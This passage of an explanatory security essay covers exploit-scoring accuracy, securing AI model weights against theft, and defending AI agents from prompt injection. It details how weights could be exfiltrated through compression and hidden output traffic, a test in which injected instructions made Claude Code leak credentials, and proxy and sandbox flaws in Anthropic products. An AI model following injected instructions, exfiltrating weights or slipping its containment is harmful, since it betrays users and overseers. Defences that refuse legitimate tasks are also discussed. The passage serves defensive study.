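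If attackers were deliberately avoiding flaws with high EPSS scores, the scores should quickly become less accurate. Empirical Security says the accuracy of version 3 declined only slightly over two years. This may be because defenders haven't given attackers much reason to switch to other flaws. CyberScoop reports that Verizon found organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws from CISA's catalogue that they faced in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median repair took 43 days. If most companies began promptly repairing the flaws with the highest scores, the scores would probably become less accurate.

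### When exploits become cheaper

AI models have made it easier to turn a published flaw into a working exploit, so the historical share of exploited flaws may no longer be a reliable guide to the future share. The 2026 data doesn't yet show a surge in exploitation. Garrity found 10 percent more newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year than in the previous six months, but 45 percent more published flaws. Newly exploited flaws were equivalent to 1.4 percent of those published, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. They had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3 percent.

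Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows the opposite trend, a rise from under 0.1 percent of disclosures in 2022 to 0.8 percent in 2025. The two vendors use different definitions, and neither share helps much in deciding how many flaws to fix, because a share can fall when researchers publish more harmless flaws. The number of exploited flaws in the products a company runs is more useful.

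If exploits become easier to develop, a ranking could also become less useful even if its order doesn't change. In the company with 1,000 flaws, the 60 with the highest EPSS scores included 28 that attackers would use, and the other 940 included 10. Suppose easier development triples the second number to 30 but doesn't change the first, because attackers already had exploits for the obvious targets. The same 60 flaws are still the best to repair first, and efficiency is still 47 percent, but coverage falls from 74 to 48 percent. If the ranking were no better than chance among the other 940, restoring the old coverage would take roughly 460 more repairs. The steady number of early attacks suggests that such an increase hadn't happened by mid-2026, though many flaws are first attacked months or years after publication.

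*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) goes further and argues that EPSS and severity scores have already failed as tools for deciding what to repair first. In its data, the exploited flaws with the highest EPSS scores were attacked later than the others, and nearly half of those attacked fastest had low scores. This is a problem for anyone using EPSS to set deadlines. But the data cover only exploited flaws, so they can't show whether EPSS serves its purpose of separating those flaws from the far larger number that attackers ignore. Mayoral-Vilches's company also sells the kind of automated defence he recommends.

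Estimates of how fast attackers move vary widely. Mayoral-Vilches uses the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset of 3,549 flaws and their exploits. The 2018 figure for Google's series comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches | Median, disclosure to first known exploit | 771 days (2018) | 0 days (2025) |
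| Kutscher | Mean, patch to first exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025, estimate) |
| Garrity | Median, publication to first evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Median, disclosure to first evidence of exploitation, if later | – | 298 days (all years) |

A negative number means attacks began before the patch existed. A few flaws that attackers used long before anyone else knew about them can make a mean negative, even if attackers used most flaws afterwards.

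The Zero Day Clock groups flaws by the year of disclosure. A flaw published in 2025 that attackers first use in 2028 is not in the data yet, so the latest years contain only the fast cases. That bias can't explain the whole decline, because the median had already fallen to about five days for 2023. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that most of the decline came before AI agents were in general use. Garrity's figures cover every flaw added to the catalogue in a given period, including old ones, which makes his medians longer.

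Dates are often wrong as well. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 2,401 of their 3,756 exploitation dates were only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. In an earlier version of their data, one program had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. Correcting this cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. The measures that cover more than one period all show attackers getting faster, but a defender shouldn't base a repair deadline on any one of them.

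Attackers exploit some flaws too soon for a ranking of published flaws to help. The counts in Martinuz and Ceravolo's study imply that 132 of the flaws from 2025 entered CISA's catalogue within about seven months of publication, 70 of them in the first week. By Garrity's count, attackers had used 23 percent of the newly exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, a slightly smaller share than in 2025. No score for published flaws could have warned defenders about those in time. Removing unnecessary permissions helps even against such flaws. In the seven-node company, cutting the edges into the backup account protects the directory from an attacker on the receptionist's laptop, whichever flaw let them in.

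US federal rules have begun to combine facts about a flaw with facts about the machine that has it. A June directive from CISA (2026) tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. Its criteria, as Garrity lists them, are evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much technical damage it does, and whether the machine is exposed to the public. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, according to CyberScoop, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. None of the criteria covers where an attacker could go next, so an agency that follows the directive still needs a map of its own network.

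## Protecting model weights: one asset with many routes to it

A company that trains AI models can easily identify its most valuable asset: the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They hold the result of all the money, data and computing that went into training. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. People who want to concentrate defences on a few components and people who want to cover every attack surface can agree on all of this and still disagree about where to assign the next security engineer.

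Weights suit concentrated defence partly because they are so large. The biggest models took up terabytes in 2024, so copying one takes time and creates traffic that defenders can notice. Few people need direct access to the weights, since most work with a model requires only its outputs. A company can also limit how many copies exist and search its network for stray copies.

Weights are hard to protect because a machine must load them to run the model. A company with millions of users needs many such machines, all online and processing requests from strangers. RAND wants engineers to develop hardware that protects weights the way existing devices protect signing keys. But a large model runs on racks of specialised chips, which are much harder to seal than those devices.

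### Thirty-eight methods of attack

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights. They found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these against real systems.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the vendor doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
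| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in the login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier's software |
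| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or threatening an employee |

RAND concluded that defences need to be "varied and comprehensive", because extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A company may encrypt its main copy of the weights perfectly and still lose the model if a researcher has left a second copy on an ordinary server. This weakest-link argument for covering every surface applies even though nobody disputes which asset matters.

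The figure of 38 slightly overstates the number of separate routes to the weights. RAND counted a method as successful if it brought an attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed other methods to finish the job. Many of the 38 are therefore first or middle steps, and attacks that start differently may end the same way, by sending a very large file out over the network.

RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable group of attackers. In the last column, an independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail.

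| Level | Attackers it should stop | Limit on data leaving | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No rate limit | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | No rate limit | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | One option for staff who run their own code on the weights: under 1% of the weights' size a year | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | About 5% a year across all connections, enforced by hardware | 4 |
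| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Isolated network, except for weights in production use | 8 |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It recommended eight urgent measures, most of which a company could carry out in about a year. Four narrow what the company has to guard: keeping copies on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, hardening the software through which people use the weights, and adopting confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. The other four are broader: a security plan covering every kind of threat, a programme against insider threats, several layers of defence, and realistic test attacks by outside experts.

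The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones improved security the most, so a company can't use the lists to decide what to fund next.

### How long it takes to copy a model

An outbound bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than that, however they got in. Defenders therefore don't need to predict which flaw or stolen password the attacker will use, as long as the weights have to leave over the network.

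Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long a theft would take when attackers hide the weights in the answers sent to user accounts they control. A similar formula that counts sites instead of accounts is

*T* = *M* / (*c* × *R* × *n* × *s*),

where *T* is the number of days, *M* the size of the weights, *c* how many times smaller compression makes them, *R* the daily limit at each site, *n* the number of sites the attacker uses, and *s* the share of outgoing traffic the attacker can use. If each site has a chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the attacker finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

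Suppose a model takes up 1,000 GB, each site can send out up to 10 GB a day, and an attacker can hide stolen data in a tenth of that. Defenders at each site have a 1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day.

| Situation | Days to copy | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| One site, no compression | 1,000 | Under 0.01% |
| One site, compressed 16 times | 62.5 | 53% |
| Five sites, compressed 16 times | 12.5 | 53% |
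| One site, compressed 100 times | 10 | 90% |
| One site, compressed 16 times, limit raised to 100 GB a day | 6.25 | 94% |

Compression makes the biggest difference here. Brown and colleagues report compressing a small model 16 times with little loss of performance after retraining the recovered copy. The need for retraining makes this method impractical for everyday service, but a thief would only have to do it once. Their figure of 100 times or more is less certain because, for larger models, it relies on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on how well a recovered model worked. RAND had already advised companies to assume the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file, partly because lower-precision copies still perform well.

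Using five sites saves the attacker time but doesn't reduce the risk of detection, because each site has its own chance of detecting the attacker. If nobody monitors the extra sites, using them saves time and also lowers the risk of detection. In the last row, the company raises its limit to serve more customers, which lets the attacker send out ten times as much without taking up a larger share of the traffic.

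Stealing the weights must take longer than defenders need to notice and react. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that ten hours would clearly be too short.

Small allowances also add up. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 people may each take 1 GB a month out of the secure environment. That comes to 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of a 1,000 GB model file. RAND's other example would keep the total below 1 percent. If the model's effective size is a tenth of the file, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could steal it in two months.

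### The traffic that customers need

The limits are hardest to apply to a public service. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text-only service receives ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. RAND's SL4 limit of 5 percent a year would let a site with a 1,000 GB model send out 137 megabytes a day, enough for about 4,600 such users. Serving ten million users would take about 2,200 sites. Each site would comply with the limit, but together they would send out 300 GB a day, as much data as the whole model contains every three or four days.

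RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different systems, because a very low limit is workable for a cluster used by a hundred researchers but not for a popular chatbot.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* recommends narrowing the gap by compressing the text sent to users, since text generally compresses much better than weights. If that shrank the text tenfold, the same limit would be enough for about 46,000 users per site. The paper also suggests having the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the user.

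Another approach is to make it harder to hide stolen weights in ordinary traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a separate server that checks a random sample of the model's answers. The attacker must not be able to predict or change which answers the server checks. Weights could also leak through this server, but it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so the limit on its outgoing data can be extremely low.

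### From early limits to sealed enclaves

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting outbound bandwidth as part of its ASL-3 security standard. It described the limits as preliminary and aimed to reach rates so low that an attacker who had already broken into its systems would still have great difficulty copying the weights before someone noticed.

Anthropic listed the outbound limits among more than 100 new controls and called them more experimental than the others it highlighted. Under another control, employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. The company also restricted which programs could run on staff computers and tightened its review of code changes. The number of controls doesn't show how Anthropic divided its spending, but the company clearly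 did not treat the outbound limits as a substitute for the other controls.

A second benefit of setting the limit was that Anthropic's staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. A company can't cap traffic through an exit it doesn't know about, so even this concentrated measure started with a broad search. Anthropic also expected that it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connections.

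Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose such a network. They wrote the draft for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest level by 2028 or 2029. They assume attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Thiergart and colleagues' design puts the weights in "weight enclaves", each at a single site and running only approved, signed code. Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave. Anthropic's limits are meant to give defenders time to notice a theft, but this cap is supposed to prevent one even if nobody notices. That means *p* is zero in the formula, so copying the weights has to take longer than any attacker could usefully wait. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

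The design keeps outputs small by not offering the models to the public. The wider network around the enclaves has no outside connections, so a company couldn't use it to serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly planning for a company that uses its best models for internal AI research, which they expect to be worth more than selling access.

Even so, most of their requirements concern other things, including shielded buildings, staff vetting, tamper-resistant chips and inspections of suppliers' hardware. Many of these measures also protect the cap, since a dishonest technician could remove it and a compromised supplier could weaken it before delivery. These designers agree on which asset to protect, but they don't have fewer surfaces to defend as a result. The cap does make a typical network break-in less useful to an attacker, who still has to get the weights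 out after reaching them.

### What a limit on the way out misses

Someone who carries a storage drive out of the building avoids the network limit. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices from secure areas and require people to work there in pairs. But their design also creates a way around the limit, because any transfer too large for it must travel on encrypted physical media. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) proposes network limits that still allow regular backups. Every such arrangement needs as much protection as the limit itself, according to Anderson's rule about exemptions.

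Insiders threaten both the weights and the controls around them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only what the company calls basic insiders. It excludes employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, as well as state-sponsored groups that specifically target the company. Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for one such employee to act alone, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the standard stops them. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough for the highest security level without government help.

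Attackers may also get much of what they want without copying the weights. They can train an imitation on the model's answers, which take far less bandwidth to send than the weights, though Brown and colleagues report that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that attackers can also work out approximate weights or details of a model's design by querying it repeatedly, and suggests limiting or monitoring access if this becomes a practical threat. A limit on outbound data also doesn't stop an intruder from altering the weights or running the model where it is.

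The research methods behind a model are even harder to contain than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the earlier work to these methods, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining five security levels for protecting them. A few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal a method, and the knowledge is spread across documents, devices and people's memories. RAND's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete method. A bandwidth limit would be almost useless here because it protects weights only as long as they are large.

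## Protecting AI agents: limiting privileges or resisting malicious input

A cap on outgoing data protects much less against harm from an AI agent than against theft of model weights, because an agent can cause serious harm with one short email or one payment. Defenders have to decide which actions to allow the agent (the environment layer) and how far to rely on the model to resist malicious text (the model layer).

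### A deputy that nobody can fix

Capabilities could have fixed Tymshare's confused compiler, but David C argues that no such fix exists for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". The model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train it to prioritize its user's instructions, or mark outside text as data, but the underlying technology doesn't make that distinction. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder. He is warier of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

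He therefore wants designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary program code that applies the same rule every time, instead of just trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

An online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista produced the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the company's files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Narisetty and colleagues connect many recent defences to a similar idea in Biba's 1977 model of data integrity, where a program that reads less trustworthy data becomes less trusted itself and may no longer change anything more trustworthy.

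The rule would have stopped Email-Bot from forwarding the inbox in response to the spam message, but it would also block much of what people want an assistant to do. For example, if a customer emails to ask for a copy of an invoice, the assistant drops to the customer's privileges when it reads the message and can no longer open the invoice folder.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, is designed to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. It has two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code one step at a time. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send the September invoice to the address in Priya's latest email.

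1. The privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: fetch Priya's latest email, extract the address, find the invoice, send it to the address.
2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from Priya's email, and labels the invoice with the people who may read it. Anything the program derives from these values inherits their labels.
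5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. If the address doesn't belong to someone who may read the invoice, it blocks the message or asks the employee.

If Priya's email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote the program never sees the email. An attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, and the program would then try to send the invoice there. Separating the models protects only the sequence of actions, so the labels are needed to protect the data used in them.

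The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated settings such as banking and office work, with attacks planted in what the agent reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for the undefended agent, and blocked every attack of the kinds it was designed to stop. CaMeL's models read about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent and wrote 2.7 times as much. Developers also have to rewrite an existing agent to use CaMeL.

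AgentDojo suits CaMeL, so the loss of seven percentage points may understate the loss on other tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads. Most resemble paying a named bill, where the agent can work out every step in advance. They wrote 60 harder tasks that all require replanning and take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial plan did much worse on them.

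CaMeL is not designed to stop attacks that only produce misleading text, so the quarantined model can still return a false summary. Its developers also demonstrated two leaks through side channels, in which information escapes without its label. For example, if a program visits a web page only when a salary in a private file is above a certain figure, the page's owner learns something about the salary from whether the visit happens, even though the program never sends the number.

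The labels also have to be correct when they are assigned. Narisetty and colleagues point out that nearly all such schemes trust whatever the user enters. Pasted text was one of the assistant's eight kinds of input, and if an employee pastes a stranger's words into a request, the system treats them as the employee's own. The code that assigns labels is therefore part of the trusted computing base, but designers have given it little attention.

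### One agent to read, another to act

Cheng and Tsao (2026), who work for a security company, tested a simpler separation in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, citing how Provos and colleagues had split OpenSSH. They divided an email assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, into a reader and an actor. The reader sees the raw messages and can only store a summary. The actor can send mail but sees only the summary. As a second measure, Cheng and Tsao made the summary follow a fixed structure, with fields for the sender, subject, content and action items.

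Cheng and Tsao took their attacks from a public contest that received 461,640 attempts to hijack an email assistant. After filtering and removing duplicates, they had 22,899 that had worked on older models. Only 649 of these, or 2.8 percent, worked on an undivided assistant using the newer gpt-5-mini, a sign that models have become better at resisting known attacks. Cheng and Tsao then tested each version of the defence against those 649.

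| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no added defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured messages | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents was clearly much more effective than structuring the messages, but the exact figures are less reliable. The undefended rate is 100 percent because Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had already succeeded once. Models don't always respond the same way twice, so some of these attacks might have failed on a second try even without a defence. The difference between two successful attacks and none could easily be chance, and zero successes in 649 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5 percent.

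The larger problem is that nobody adapted the attacks to the new design. Cheng and Tsao describe the separation as a hard constraint that holds however persuasive an attack is, which is true of the reader because it cannot send mail. But the actor can send mail, and it reads the reader's summaries, which injected content reached 63.7 percent of the time. An attack written to survive summarising might still work. A filter checked the summaries for suspicious content, but in the experiment it only recorded what it found.

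The contest's assistant also had an easy job, because it was summarising email and had no good reason to send anything. An assistant that answers customers has to pass on what they asked for, and each extra detail in the summary gives an attacker more opportunity.

### Checking each tool call

A defender can also check an agent's tool calls before they run, without splitting the agent into parts. Progent compares the name and contents of every tool call with a set of rules, such as one that allows mail only to addresses inside the company. It can be added to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. Program code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's request and can relax them based on what the agent later reads.

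Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at the rule-writing model. Their injected text presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already approved, to try to make the model change the rules to allow it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran everything three times on part of AgentDojo. The attack columns below show the share of task-and-attack pairs in which the attacker succeeded. The last two columns show the share of the user's tasks the agent completed under the standard attack.

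| Setting | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. This evidence is encouraging but weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction as routine also made it less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They tried only one hand-made design and did not test attacks built by automated optimisation or attacks that use only actions the rules already allow. They worry most about the second kind, because a rule that allows mail to colleagues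 would not block a harmful message to a colleague.

Progent's drawbacks varied widely between settings. In banking, it stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In email and calendar work, it halved the number of completed tasks, although no attack had succeeded there even without it. A company that looked only at the average would miss both results. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. These drawbacks may be smaller for a company using a leading model, since a stronger model might write better rules and block less legitimate work.

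### When the agent has to act on what it reads

These designs mostly try to keep outsiders' text from influencing what the agent does, but many jobs require that influence. A manager might tell an agent to approve a payment once the supplier confirms delivery, or a programmer might tell it to follow the set-up instructions in a file. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, call these context-dependent tasks. They reviewed 41 defences published up to October 2025 and found that 34 could not support them, at least without a person's help.

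Filters and special training can cause this problem as well as strict limits on actions. The 34 include such defences because a model trained to ignore instructions in files can't follow a set-up file either. Li and colleagues saw the same problem with some filters, which removed helpful instructions, such as a request to log in first, so agents could finish almost no tasks. All seven defences that Wang and colleagues counted as supporting context-dependent tasks work by checking or restricting the agent's actions.

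Progent is one of the seven that support such tasks in principle, but in Wang and colleagues' own tests on the small model GPT-4o-mini, the agent using it completed fewer than 30 percent of its tasks. It finished faster than the undefended agent, partly because it refused so many tasks early. Progent and similar defences stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent use a tool the user hadn't asked for, but did little against attacks that changed an account number, supplied a false fact or distorted a comparison. If a forged invoice changes the supplier's account number, the assistant still calls the right payment tool at the right time, so checking which tools it may use doesn't catch the attack.

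*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this kind of attack judgment manipulation. The agent has to read data to make a decision, and false data can change that decision even if the agent doesn't mistake the data for a command. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still be vulnerable, as human clerks are.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) develops this into a general argument using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. The paper applies the same criteria to an agent's actions. Suppose an email asks the assistant to file a travel refund and adds that the department head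 has approved it. The assistant should file the refund if the claim is true, but an email with exactly the same words is an attack if the claim is false. A system that ignores all such claims also rejects genuine approvals.

The proof compares an attack and a genuine request that look identical to the agent, so the agent must act with the same probability *p* in both cases. The attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

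Whether it is worse to pay a fraudulent refund request or refuse a genuine one depends on the stakes. Suppose one request in 100 is fraudulent, and wrongly refusing a genuine one costs $10 of somebody's time. Paying every request is then cheaper than refusing them all as long as each fraud costs less than $990. A $500 cap on automatic refunds would keep the loss below that level, so an environment-layer limit can justify giving the model more freedom. If fraudsters learn that the assistant pays, and one request in ten becomes fraudulent, paying them all is cheaper only if each fraud costs less than $90.

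Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show an agent will always face such indistinguishable situations. A company can separate the two cases by looking up the approval in its expense system, requiring a cryptographic signature or asking the employee. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian still expect attackers to find claims that no available check covers, which is plausible for a general-purpose assistant but less so for one that only handles refunds. Checks like the company's operate outside the model, so the argument is stronger against ignoring outside text than against environment-layer defences in general.

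The model's judgement still matters where no check exists, and clear instructions can improve it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave three models a colleague's email containing two requests, one for an internal task the user had authorised and one for a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. No attacker was involved. In 100 scenarios, gpt-5.2 sent the outside message 65 percent of the time, gpt-5.4 34 percent and claude-sonnet-4-6 6 percent. When the user's instructions also said that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12 percent for gpt-5.2 and zero for the other two. Adding that instruction takes almost no effort, but the company could also build a rule this simple into the mail-sending tool, where it would work for all three models.

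Designers can also limit what the model decides. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) recommends replacing raw text from outsiders with limited information and a restricted set of choices. For example, the model might only report whether an email requests a refund and for how much, instead of reading the whole email and deciding what to do. The model can still be wrong, but an attacker has fewer ways to exploit the mistake.

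Two recent tests, *LivePI* (2026) and *MetaPI* (2026), put agents in more realistic settings than AgentDojo's and had different results on how much usefulness a secure agent has to give up. In *LivePI*, a two-layer defence for OpenClaw with seven custom rules reduced successful attacks to zero, and the agent did almost as well as before on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. *MetaPI* tested eight published defences, including CaMeL, and found that none combined high usefulness with strong security against adaptive attacks.

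The two results may be compatible. The rules in *LivePI* covered the particular dangers of its test environment, which included a cryptocurrency wallet and firewall settings, while the defences in *MetaPI* were general-purpose designs. A company that runs one assistant can list its dangerous actions and write rules for them, as in *LivePI*, but a company selling a general-purpose agent can't, so its situation is closer to *MetaPI*'s.

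### How Anthropic's boundaries failed

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes what happened to such limits in commercial use. Anthropic's engineers first restrict what the agent can reach, then use the model layer to guide its behaviour within those limits.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running commands, changing files or using the network. Users approved about 93 percent of the requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox that blocks network access by default and lets the agent write only inside its working folder. This cut permission requests by 84 percent.

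In a February 2026 exercise that showed why limits on an agent's privileges matter, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee an ordinary-looking request to paste instructions into Claude Code. One of the steps told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the instructions 25 times, and the credentials leaked in 24. All 25 runs used the same attack, so the figure isn't a success rate for phishing in general.

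The instructions came from the model's authorised user, so there was little to mark them as malicious. Anthropic notes that a human contractor would have followed them too, and concludes that only limits on network connections and file access would have stopped the leak. Screening incoming documents would not have helped. A system like CaMeL would have treated the pasted request as trusted, but a rule about who may receive credentials could still have blocked the transfer.

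The limits also had flaws. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, allows connections only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files through that service to an attacker's account. The proxy would allow the upload because it checked only the destination address, which was approved.

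The mistake resembles the one at Tymshare, because the proxy didn't check whose authority the request relied on. Anthropic's fix also resembles Hardy's. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry a token issued for that user's session, so an attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic's engineers concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there, so even a short list of approved addresses can leave a large attack surface.

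Claude Code had a different flaw. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three ways to make it run code from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The check worked but came too late, so it didn't meet Anderson's requirement that it always be invoked.

Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools in its products held, while parts that its engineers had built around them failed. The standard tools included the software that runs the virtual machines and gVisor, which confines programs on a shared server. A convincing explanation is that other people have been attacking and repairing these tools for years. But the evidence is a handful of incidents that Anthropic selected and described itself, and it would not include undiscovered flaws in the standard tools. It is still a good reason for a team with little time to use established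 tools and spend its review time on the custom code that connects them.

Isolation can also make monitoring harder. The security software that many companies run on their laptops to detect intruders can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring. The loss is serious, because the State Department discovered the theft of its mail in 2023 through its own monitoring.

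Pressure to make products reliable can also weaken a boundary. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the part that directs the agent out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It also moved out some connectors to other programs, partly because certain tools didn't work from inside. Anthropic considers the first change a minor loss of security. But under Anderson's rule about exemptions, the parts now outside also need protection.

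Even a well-designed boundary fails if someone sets it up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

The attack surface of these boundaries includes start-up files, approved services, the proxy and the settings, but it is still smaller than the range of text an agent might read. Engineers can also permanently fix a known flaw in a proxy, while an attacker whose injected text fails can rephrase it and try again.

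### What governments put first

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes five categories of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The agencies call strict least privilege "critical" and warn that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They list privilege first but don't claim to have ordered the categories by importance.

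The first example is a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. Supporters of concentrated defence would blame the excessive privileges, while supporters of broad coverage would point to the neglected tool. Both readings are fair, and fixing either problem would have blocked this attack.

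The recommendations also support both approaches. The agencies recommend least privilege and a fresh check of an agent's identity before every privileged action. They also want security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including filters for prompt injection, though they expect input controls to only partly reduce many common risks. Most firmly, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them unrestricted access.

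They also recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. Anthropic's experience suggests that this works only if requests are rare. If an AI office assistant asked its user to approve fifty emails a day, the user would soon approve them without reading them. Program code would have to handle the ordinary messages and leave only the unusual ones to a person.

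This guidance supports both controlling outgoing mail and screening image attachments. For the company with one engineer to spare for a month, the phishing exercise is a reason to start with outgoing mail, because that attack didn't use an attachment and no filter on incoming files would have detected it.

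## Does raising the attacker's cost protect software?

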